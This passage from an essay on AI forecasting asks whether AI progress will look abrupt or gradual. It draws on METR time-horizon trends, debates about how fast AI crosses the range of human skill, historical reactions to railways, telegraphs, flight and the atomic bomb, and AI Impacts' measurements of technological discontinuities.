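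METR's time-horizon formula has the same shape as the Elo formula. If its slope, β, is 1, the horizon has to grow 81-fold for an AI system's success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%. That is 6.3 doublings, or about 25 months at four months per doubling. A company that tested AI on such tasks once a year might see success rates of 10%, then 47%, then 88%. After the first test, the company would have good reason to call the technology useless for the job, but two years later it could hand over most of the work to AI.

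The horses also disappeared more slowly than Jones suggests. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules combined on farms in the late 1910s, 19 million in 1930, about 14.5 million in 1940, just under 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960. The number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and a fall of nearly 90% took more than 40 years. The losses were fairly steady, at roughly 5 to 7 million animals a decade.

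There was no single threshold at which engines replaced horses. A tractor became worthwhile on a large, flat grain farm long before it did on a small or hilly one, and many farmers had to wait until they could afford one. Steam railways gave horses more work, carrying goods to and from stations, but cars, lorries and tractors with internal combustion engines later replaced them. Jones's steady rate of improvement leaves out this change from steam to internal combustion. AI could also reach different workplaces at different times, and then even a sharp threshold for each task would produce gradual change across the economy.

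### How quickly can AI cross the range of human skill?

If people differ little in ability compared with the distance AI has already covered, AI could go from below average to better than anyone almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has argued that this is likely, and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* sets out the argument. Measured by the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, the gap between an average person and Einstein looks tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people tend to imagine the two as about the same size. An AI system that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein in a day.

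Go seemed to support this view. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old, but only because it was given an 11-stone handicap. Alexander writes that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked at longer records and found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo's large leap.

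The chess calculation helps explain how a program can take decades to overtake human players as a group and still produce the sudden change Jones describes. Casual players may have ratings below 1,000, while the best have ratings above 2,800. A program that gains 50 points a year needs more than 36 years to cover that range, but only about 15 to go from losing nearly every game against a particular player to winning nearly every game. Each player sees a fairly rapid reversal, but the reversals for the weakest and strongest players happen decades apart.

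This still doesn't explain why human ability varies so widely. Grace suggests that harmful mutations can make people differ greatly in ability even if their brains have nearly the same design. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that tells us little about how hard it is to build a better one. Alexander adds that an average person might still differ far more from a mouse than from Einstein, which Grace's explanation leaves unresolved.

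Alexander also considers whether human brains are poorly suited to chess and good players have found a way to use more of their brain's power. But driving relies on vision and coordination, for which brains are well adapted, and when he wrote, self-driving cars had also been stuck between the worst and best human drivers for some time. Perhaps AI is superhuman at some parts of a task, such as reacting quickly, and subhuman at others, such as coping with ice, so its average falls within the human range. He finds it surprising that this should happen so often.

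He thinks the explanation that best fits the data is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. As rough evidence, he cites a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That difference is about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, though he admits that brain size is a very weak proxy for intelligence. However, if evolution produced such large gains so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

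More recent systems have crossed parts of the human range much faster than chess programs did. On the MATH benchmark, a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Minerva passed the student's score in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% in 2024. Two people are a crude measure of human ability, and a test of short problems leaves out most of what mathematicians do. But AI systems crossed that interval in a little over two years, so the decades Grace describes for chess aren't a minimum for other skills.

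### Small releases and large ones

How often developers release models also affects how fast progress feels. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were disappointed. That month Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found major improvements in both. But OpenAI had released several models stronger than GPT-4, including o1, in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who had used them had already experienced much of the improvement.

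The size of the jump users see depends on how often models are released. METR's time horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to roughly three hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, users would have seen the whole increase at once. If the same increase had been spread evenly over eight releases, someone comparing each model only with the previous one would have seen the horizon grow by about 61% each time.

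The students in Wagenaar and Timmers' experiment made a similar mistake: they gave lower forecasts when they saw the same growth in seven steps rather than three. The experiment didn't involve AI models, so the parallel is only suggestive. If it holds, frequent releases would make progress feel slow and lead people to expect less from the next few years.

Long gaps between releases make steady progress look sudden. If the time horizon of a developer's best model doubles every four months but the company releases nothing for two years, the public will see a 64-fold increase on release day. The company's own researchers, who used every version along the way, will have seen six doublings.

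## Did earlier technological steps look like breaks to the people living through them?

Contemporaries left plenty of testimony about whether earlier technological steps looked like breaks, and it is mixed. People who predict a break are often told that every earlier step looked like one at the time and turned out to be continuous. If so, the sense that AI is about to change everything is no evidence that it will. Whether the metrics stayed on trend is a separate question.

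### Ruptures that people declared

In 1843 railways opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans. The poet Heinrich Heine, who lived in Paris, ranked them with gunpowder and printing, and wrote that they had killed space and left only time. In 1860 the novelist William Makepeace Thackeray placed stagecoaches in the same vanished world as knights in armour and ancient Britons. He compared people who remembered life before the railway to Noah's family coming out of the Ark.

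People usually described what railways and telegraphs did as the "annihilation of space and time", a phrase older than either invention. In the 1720s Alexander Pope had printed a lover's plea that the gods "annihilate but space and time" as an example of bad verse. A journalist who used the phrase in the 1840s may have been amazed by the new technology, or may only have been repeating a cliché.

People sometimes declared a break before the technology worked reliably. When the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic carried messages in August 1858, New York celebrated with fireworks, and two American writers, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick, announced that old hostilities between nations could no longer exist. But Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting had taken about 16 hours to transmit, and the cable failed within weeks. A lasting connection came only in 1866.

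Observers were quickest to call the atomic bomb a break. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told his advisers in May 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, that it meant a new relationship between man and the universe. Less than two weeks after Hiroshima, the editor Norman Cousins published an essay called "Modern Man Is Obsolete". But the aircraft designer Alexander de Seversky visited Hiroshima and argued that 200 bombers with ordinary incendiaries could have done the same damage. The strategist Bernard Brodie, by contrast, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would from then on be to avert wars instead of winning them. On warfare, those who saw a break have the better case. But Paul Boyer's history *By the Bomb's Early Light* also records confident predictions of atomic-powered cars, which never arrived.

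In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation had begun an era as different from the industrial age as that age was from the agricultural one. It expected production to need less and less human labour, so it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

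Two years later, a national commission on automation reported to Johnson that technical change had sped up in recent decades, but that no sharp break had occurred and none was likely in the next ten years. US unemployment fell from above 5% when the memorandum appeared to below 4% by the time the commission reported, and was 3.5% in 1969. A tax cut and the Vietnam War helped to bring it down, so the fall doesn't prove that machines were displacing nobody, but it shows that the economy could still employ nearly everyone who wanted work.

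### Changes that people missed

The Industrial Revolution is the strongest evidence that some steps did not look like breaks to the people living through them. The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls it "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". He writes that an ordinary person in 1790s England knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that there was another at home. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, ruled out such a transformation.

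They had a good argument. Production needs labour, capital and land, and of these only land is fixed in supply. Nearly everything came from the land, including food, wool, timber and the charcoal used to smelt iron. Producing more therefore meant farming worse land or working the same land harder, and either way each extra worker and each extra pound of investment would yield less. Growth would slow and then stop. Ricardo thought the laws of nature made this permanent.

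Coal removed the limit because its energy did not depend on the year's plant growth. According to figures Wrigley summarises in a VoxEU article, coal already provided half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, long before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and 92% by the 1850s. But coal use per head had doubled only about every fifty years since Tudor times, so someone with a forty-year career would not have seen it double.

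Historians disagree about how much economists of the time noticed the Industrial Revolution. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* argues that economists living on the eve of it or in the middle of it "could hardly help but be impressed" by the changes. Adam Smith's failure to notice is understandable, since according to Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, only the first signs were visible in his lifetime. *The Coal Question Before Jevons* (2019) describes a debate in the early nineteenth century among economists, politicians and geologists about how long British coal would last. Some feared that it would run out, while others considered it inexhaustible and expected endless growth.

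There was also less to see than the name "Industrial Revolution" suggests. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997), in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?*, writes that as late as 1830, a traveller could cross most of Britain without passing a factory chimney. The modern sector employed perhaps a tenth of the workforce, and by some estimates real wages did not rise much until the mid-1840s. Ricardo noticed the machines but did not foresee the long growth they made possible. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting his earlier view that machinery benefits everyone and warning that it often harms workers.

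Most newspapers missed the Wright brothers' first flights, even though they were a single, visible event. On 17 December 1903 the brothers flew four times near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, for up to 59 seconds. A telegram home gave the time as 57 seconds. According to their biographer Fred C. Kelly, the local Associated Press representative replied that 57 minutes might have been news. In 1904 the brothers invited reporters to a field near Dayton, Ohio, but the machine barely left the ground and the reporters lost interest. When it flew a full circle that September, Amos Root witnessed the flight and published an account in his magazine for beekeepers. In October 1905 the brothers stayed up for 39 minutes and covered 24 miles. Three months later *Scientific American* still doubted them, partly because it thought American reporters could not have overlooked such flights. Many European sceptics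 held out until Wilbur flew in France in August 1908.

The Wright brothers were partly to blame for the slow recognition of their flights, since they guarded their design and did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. The press also had reason to be wary, because editors had heard many false claims of powered flight, and Samuel Langley's government-funded machine had fallen into the Potomac nine days before the flights at Kitty Hawk. An editor who had dismissed every such report until December 1903 would have been right every time. Kevin Kelly's view that people inside a transition cannot perceive it doesn't fit this case well, because a beekeeper who went to look could see that the brothers had an aeroplane.

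### Henry Adams and the law of acceleration

Henry Adams, an American historian born in 1838, tried to measure the speed of change while living through it. Before he was six, he wrote, he had seen four impossibilities become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early form of photograph. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he chose the world's coal output as his measure.

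Adams estimated that the power people obtained from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. He also estimated that people in 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton as they had in 1840, so the tonnage itself must have grown only 16 to 21 times, doubling about every 14 or 15 years. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower. He called this accurate enough for his purposes but named no ship from 1835 for comparison.

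He acknowledged that he had no figures for the years before 1820. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, adding that a theorist could assume whatever he liked. As a general law, he proposed that the force acting on the human mind squares itself from one century to the next, but remarked that "any other formula would do as well". Only sixty years of his trend were based on data, which was rough, and the rest was guesswork covering several centuries.

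Adams knew that people had been wrong to expect growth to stop. He wrote that two generations had followed John Stuart Mill in expecting a stationary period after the first explosion of power, and that the older men had died believing it. He compared his own position to holding a live wire. He predicted that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. But he thought the mind might not keep up, and ended the chapter by writing that "it would need to jump".

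A ten-year doubling time would have multiplied the world's useful power by 1,024 over the twentieth century. The energy historian Vaclav Smil estimates that world energy use grew about tenfold. Even if each unit yielded four times as much useful work in 2000 as in 1900, the increase was 40-fold, or just over five doublings instead of ten. Adams had also allowed for growth to slow, writing that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

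In 1909 he went from a rate to dates. "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", printed after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, borrows its central image from the physics of ice, water and steam. Human thought, Adams supposed, passes through phases in the same way, and each phase lasts the square root of the one before:

next phase = √(previous phase), with both in years

He dated a Mechanical Phase from 1600, around the time of Galileo, to 1900. The Religious Phase before it would have lasted 300², or 90,000 years, and the Electric Phase after it would last √300, or about 17 and a half years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase would then last about four years, until 1921, when thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities".

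Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might instead last until 2000. The next two phases would then take 20 years and about four and a half, so the last would end in about 2025. He called the effect on the last term negligible, which is true of its length, but its end date moves by more than a century.

A worse fault is that the formula takes a square root, so its results depend on the unit of time. It gives different dates when the same 300 years are entered as 3,600 months or 3 centuries.

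| Unit of time | Length of the Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 | 1905 | 1905 |
| Years | 300 | 1917 | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 | 1954 | 1978 |
| Centuries | 3 | 2073 | 2204 |

There is no historical reason to prefer the year as the unit. The end date of a real hyperbolic trend, unlike Adams's, doesn't depend on the unit. Adams also had only one phase length to work from, and he had chosen its start and end dates himself. The 90,000 years of the Religious Phase can't confirm the rule, because he got them by applying it.

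He died in March 1918, during what should have been the Ethereal Phase. Thought did not reach its limit in 1921, and physicists worked out quantum mechanics a few years later. They also abandoned the ether, the supposed medium of light after which he had named the phase. Albert Einstein had called it superfluous in 1905. The alternative date of 2025 fell in a period of rapid progress in AI, but the same rule can also produce 1921 and 2204, so the match is not evidence that the rule works.

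Adams's evidence that a phase had changed was largely the reaction of people at the time. He took the Church's alarm at Galileo as proof of one change of direction in thought, and the dismay of physicists and chemists at the discovery of radium as a measure of another. He also claimed that the dynamos at the Paris Exposition of 1900 had broken his own "historical neck". Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, asks whether they really changed how he thought, since other writers of the time also treated social and physical energy as equivalent. James (1987) traces Adams's gloomy predictions to a religious cast of mind, although Adams himself attributed them to science.

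### Anxiety comes and goes with the economy

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, find that alarm about technology has often appeared when economic growth was weak, so it is not a reliable measure of how fast technology is changing. John Maynard Keynes wrote his essay on technological unemployment after a bad decade for the British economy and revised it during the Depression. Worry that technology was out of control returned in the stagnant 1970s.

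"The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth" follows three worries from the eighteenth century onwards: that machines will take people's jobs, that technology will degrade human life, and that major progress is over. The third is the opposite of feeling that history is accelerating, and people can hold either view of the same moment. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the most important laws of physical science had all been discovered, and a year later Henry Adams wrote that power leaped from every atom.

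Predictions that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment have a poor record so far. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see mechanical saw mills, because he thought they would take work from thousands of people. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reemploy them. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader's prediction that within thirty years, by 2025, as little as 2% of the world's workforce might be enough to produce everything people needed. Machines replaced some kinds of work, but they also created demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and led to new industries that economists had not foreseen.

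Mokyr and colleagues don't dismiss the people who worried. Factories wiped out the livelihoods of handloom weavers fairly quickly after 1815, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. So people who felt a rupture were sometimes right about their own lives, even if the economy as a whole kept growing modestly. Earlier fears that proved wrong also don't show that the next ones will. The machines of the Industrial Revolution could not read, reason or make snap decisions, and Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* makes the same point more bluntly, saying that machines are now substituting for brains as well as hands and backs.

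### Novelty, speed and importance

A historian looking for reactions to the telegraph will find speeches, because newspapers printed them and later books quoted them, but won't find the reaction of a merchant who began ordering cotton by telegraph and never remarked on it. Mistaken predictions also survive because people quote them. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. People still repeat this because the Wrights flew ten weeks later, but they have no reason to repeat the many sober editorials that turned out to be roughly right.

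Even honest witnesses may be describing different things, because something can be novel without being fast or important, and the reverse. The first balloon flights, in 1783, drew enormous crowds and let people fly for the first time, yet balloons changed little in the economy. The steel pen seems mundane by comparison, but Mokyr notes that manufacturers perfected it in the 1820s and that it was universal by the middle of the century. It spared writers the constant dipping of a quill, and he suggests, half seriously, that Anthony Trollope could not have kept up his 250 words every quarter of an hour without it.

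Importance is the hardest of the three to judge at the time, because it depends on what happens later. Steam engines appeared in the early eighteenth century, but Mokyr puts most of their economic effect after 1830. A witness in 1750 could have correctly said that the engine was new and improving slowly, but could not have known that it would lead to railways. So when a contemporary called something revolutionary, it matters whether they meant that it surprised them, was improving unusually fast, or would change the world. Only the claim about speed concerns a break in a metric, and few of the famous quotations are about speed.

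### How hindsight distorts the record

Later observers can also mistake gradual change for a break. In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argues that every new artefact descends from earlier ones, and gives three reasons why inventions still look like leaps. People forget or conceal the antecedents. They turn inventors into heroes, encouraged by national pride and a patent system that credits each invention to a named person. They also mistake a large social change for a large technical one.

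The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from the seeds, shows all three. Basalla points out that people in India had long cleaned cotton with a hand-cranked roller device, and that American planters knew of machines based on the same principle. These worked on long-fibred cotton, and in 1793 Eli Whitney found a way to clean the short-fibred kind. Popular accounts say he invented the gin from nothing. Its immense consequences for cotton growing and slavery in the American South make it easy to overestimate the technical step.

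Tracing a design's ancestors, as Basalla does, shows where it came from but not how much better it performed than earlier versions. Performance can jump even when a design changes gradually, and the atomic bomb also had a traceable scientific ancestry.

In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated a distortion in the other direction. He gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some participants were not told how the war ended. Each of the others was told that one of the four outcomes had occurred, which for most of them was false. All the participants then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

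People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21% and 38%. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still rated the reported outcome too high. In a related study with Ruth Beyth, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. When later asked to recall their predictions, they tended to remember the probabilities they had given to events that took place as higher than they really were.

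These experiments were about wars and diplomacy rather than technology, and an event can look inevitable without lying on a smooth curve. But they cast doubt on the second part of the claim, that past steps turned out to be continuous. Once people know that aeroplanes followed gliders, the path between them looks obvious, whether or not anyone could have predicted it in 1902. Showing that a step was continuous requires comparing it with a trend fitted only to earlier data.

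### How much of the claim survives

Not every major technological step looked like a break to the people living through it. The Industrial Revolution changed human life more than almost anything since the invention of farming, yet the best economists of the time argued that it couldn't happen. The Wrights flew for years before most newspapers took notice. The weaker claim that remains is that a striking new technology usually leads some articulate people to declare a new era, whether or not progress has departed from its trend.

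The feeling of rupture is therefore poor evidence for a break. It would be good evidence only if people reported it much more often during real breaks than during steady progress, and we can't estimate either rate from a handful of cases remembered because they are famous. The same cases make calm equally poor evidence against a break. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo had a well-argued theory of why growth must end, while coal was already making their theory obsolete.

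## With hindsight, did major technologies continue earlier trends or break them?

Records of speed, size and cost can sometimes show whether a technology broke from earlier trends when people's accounts can't. The broadest search through such records is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. The group last substantially updated it in 2020. Economic historians have separately measured the effects of steam, electricity and computing.

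### How AI Impacts measures a jump

For each technology, the researchers chose a metric, collected its record values and decided whether earlier progress looked more like a straight line or an exponential. They then worked out how early each new record had arrived. For a straight line, the calculation is

jump = (new record − last record) / yearly rate − years since last record

Suppose someone set the last record of 600 units five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 contains 100 years of progress. Five of those years have really passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead:

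jump = doubling time × log2(new record / last record) − years since last record

AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record lies well outside any plausible continuation. The researchers judged this by eye, but some filter of this kind is necessary. For example, the formula gives Columbus's second voyage a 1,465-year jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. The researchers didn't count it as robust because there was hardly any earlier trend and nobody had been trying to cross the ocean quickly.

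The atomic bomb is a clearer case. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Gunpowder, dated to about the year 800, scores roughly 0.5. The best chemical explosive in 1942 scored 1.85. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500, even though its weight includes the casing and machinery. Therefore

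doubling time = 1,142 / log2(1.85/0.5) = 605 years

jump = 605 × log2(4,500/1.85) − 3 = about 6,800 years

The researchers round this to 7,000 years. A straight line through the same two early points gives 3.8 million years. Neither figure is a forecast of when chemists would have matched the bomb, because chemical bonds store far too little energy. The bomb is far off the trend on either assumption, but the size of the jump depends on which one is used.

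The bomb did not improve the cost of explosive power in the same way. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost $10,500, while the same explosive power from one additional early bomb cost about $16,800. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the bomb figure to $111,000. The estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements in them.

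### The ten largest clear jumps

The investigation covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had at least one large one. The researchers counted 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. The last column of the table shows the size of each jump recalculated from the same records, assuming in every case that the earlier trend was exponential.

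| Event | Metric | Last record → new record | Jump in years, AI Impacts | Jump in years, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | 13 → 62.5 m | 8,510 | 8,510 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Tonnage of largest ship | 3,853 → 22,990 | 416 | 416 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 14 → 455 knots | 2,085 | 204 |
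| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 455 → 35,000 knots | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 17 → 42 km | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 26 → 106 knots | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 → 1,067 m | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 1.85 → 4,500 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
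| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 288 → 10,000 knots | 524 | 28 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 35 → 93 kelvin | 140 | 33 |

With exponential trends, every event is still more than ten years ahead of its trend, but only five are more than a century ahead, including the 1919 flight, which barely qualifies. The second cable's lead falls from 1,335 years to 12. Its trend runs from steamships in the 1840s to the first cable, so an exponential curve already includes one enormous leap, and a second leap is close to what it predicts.

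The exponential column isn't necessarily better. Korzekwa (2020) points out in *Description vs simulated prediction* that people at the time could not tell whether the speed of steamships was growing linearly or exponentially. Later crossings showed that it was linear. A historian can use those crossings to choose the linear trend, but a forecaster in 1918 might reasonably have drawn an exponential and been less surprised by the aeroplane.

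The size of the Great Eastern's jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it used British warships instead. Their size followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. In a separate study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured the ship's length and put the jump at about 40 years, because no ship exceeded its 211 metres until 1899.

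### Could anyone have seen the jumps coming?

AI Impacts' researchers planned to record whether contemporaries had anticipated each jump and how much warning governments had, but they seem to have left those entries blank. For some events they noted whether they, or the person who suggested the case, had expected to find a jump. The answer was apparently yes for nuclear weapons and no for the Paris Gun, but these were the expectations of people who already knew the history.

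Other evidence suggests that some of the ten were predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts fast enough. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the minimum at about 7,000 knots, 24 times the speed of the fastest aircraft that had made the crossing. Anyone who noticed that the range of rockets was growing quickly could have forecast that the transatlantic speed record would leap once they could fly that far.

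The 1919 flight was a threshold effect of the same kind. The Wrights' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they were four times as fast as liners, so the record for crossing speed jumped in one day after 16 years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes.

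Physicists had some warning of the atomic bomb. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most of them began to think such a weapon was plausible in about 1939. Secrecy then limited who could make a forecast, and Korzekwa thinks nobody in 1945 may have known the state of both the American and German programmes.

Expert knowledge about superconductors, by contrast, was misleading. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule this out above about 30 kelvin. Someone who trusted the theory would have expected even the slow rise in the record temperature to stop. But in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached that limit, and a year later a related material passed 90 kelvin.

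The second telegraph cable was hardly a surprise, even though it appears in the table. The first had worked so badly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The second worked about as well as other good cables of its day. Korzekwa argues that a forecaster in the early 1860s would have asked when someone would pay for another attempt and how long it would take to lay a normal cable. Extrapolating from earlier message speeds would have helped little with either question.

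### How often trends break

The cases are a biased sample of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes starting with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, then favouring metrics with usable data. Of the 38 trends studied, 32% contained a large, robust jump, which the researchers treat as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three trends that all measure the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

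Grace calculates that even in this collection, the average trend had only one large, robust jump per thousand years, and that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. So AI Impacts can call jumps of more than ten years rare even though its researchers found 88 of them. The large, robust jumps still accounted for an average of 14% of each trend's total progress.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them easier to find in slow trends. A 12% improvement is a century of progress in a metric that doubles every 605 years, as explosive power did, while a ten-year jump in a metric that doubles every four months requires a billion-fold improvement. It is therefore unsurprising that most of the ten come from mature or slow-moving fields. AI Impacts included two trends in AI, the error rate of image classifiers up to 2012 and the rating of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and found no substantial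 jump in either. The image trend covered only two years, so even a sizeable break would have been hard to prove.

The researchers weren't mainly looking for changes of slope, but 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp one, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

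Superconductors fit that pattern. Their record temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before the jump and 5.7 kelvin per year after it. The printing press changed the growth rate of book production more clearly than the level. In Western Europe, the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. But a faster rate may not last. Within about a century of Djoser, Egyptians built a pyramid 146.5 metres high, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

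A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it broke its trend. Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, though the data are dubious, while two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like far larger jumps. Penicillin did not break the trend in American deaths from syphilis, even though treating syphilis was one of its most important early uses. Deaths fell fastest slightly before the drug was widely used, and Grace reports that it was not much more effective than its predecessor for patients who completed treatment, though it was far less unpleasant.

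### A prior from fifty technologies

A collection of suspected breaks can't show how common breaks are. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* goes further, arguing that people can draw any conclusion from the history of technology by choosing their examples. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for sudden progress. He read about each one and judged whether it contained a discontinuity.

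He decided that 19 did, 13 might and 18 probably didn't. He rated 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of all 50 technologies, including those in aviation, printing, radar, transistors and nuclear weapons. He rated steam engines and railways "medium", and classed telephones and internal combustion engines as probable continuities. He guessed that a third of the big cases would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which gives four in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up.

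To turn this into a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology with a big discontinuity took to reach it, starting from 1750 or from the technology's origin if that was later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying that by 10% gives a 0.1% yearly chance of a big discontinuity for a technology about which nothing else is known.

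The average wait depends heavily on the starting date. When he counted from the first mention of each technology and included printing, the average was 1,055 years, which would make the yearly rate ten times lower. The 88-year average also covers only technologies that had a big discontinuity, so we can't use it to judge how long a technology must go without one before we conclude that none is coming.

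For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if there is going to be one, a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Together these imply a chance of about 3% over five years. He admits that he did not derive this adjustment from any principle and might change it substantially on further thought.

Sempere's ratings are also subjective. In *Added techprior database* (2020), he rates the Wright brothers a big discontinuity because they were "more analytical and capable than any before them". That may well be true, but it describes the inventors and doesn't compare any metric with an earlier trend.

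Someone from AI Impacts raised a different objection in the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*. Sempere's entries vary in breadth, from robotics to condoms, and a broad field contains many technologies, so it is likely to include at least one jump even if jumps are very rare. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his fifty entries and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to tell the possible rates apart. If the true share were 32%, a sample of eight would contain three jumps 27% of the time and two jumps 28% of the time.

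Another commenter rejected the exercise, arguing that a historian with enough archives and enough choice of variables can make almost anything look continuous. He thought it more useful to ask whether decision-makers elsewhere experienced an abrupt change, as the Aztecs presumably did when large European ships arrived. But a forecast of the next model or engine depends on how fast builders improve the technology, not on how fast it reaches an unprepared society.

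### Steam, electricity and computing

General-purpose technologies are harder to fit into lists of records because their main effects appear in output across the economy. In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam had added to the growth of British labour productivity, counting stationary engines, railways and steamships. He used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each input by its share of national income and adds the technology's efficiency gains.

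| Period | Steam's contribution to productivity growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam had its greatest effect about a century later. It raised British productivity by less than half a per cent in total over the forty years to 1800, and by about 8% over the twenty years after 1850.

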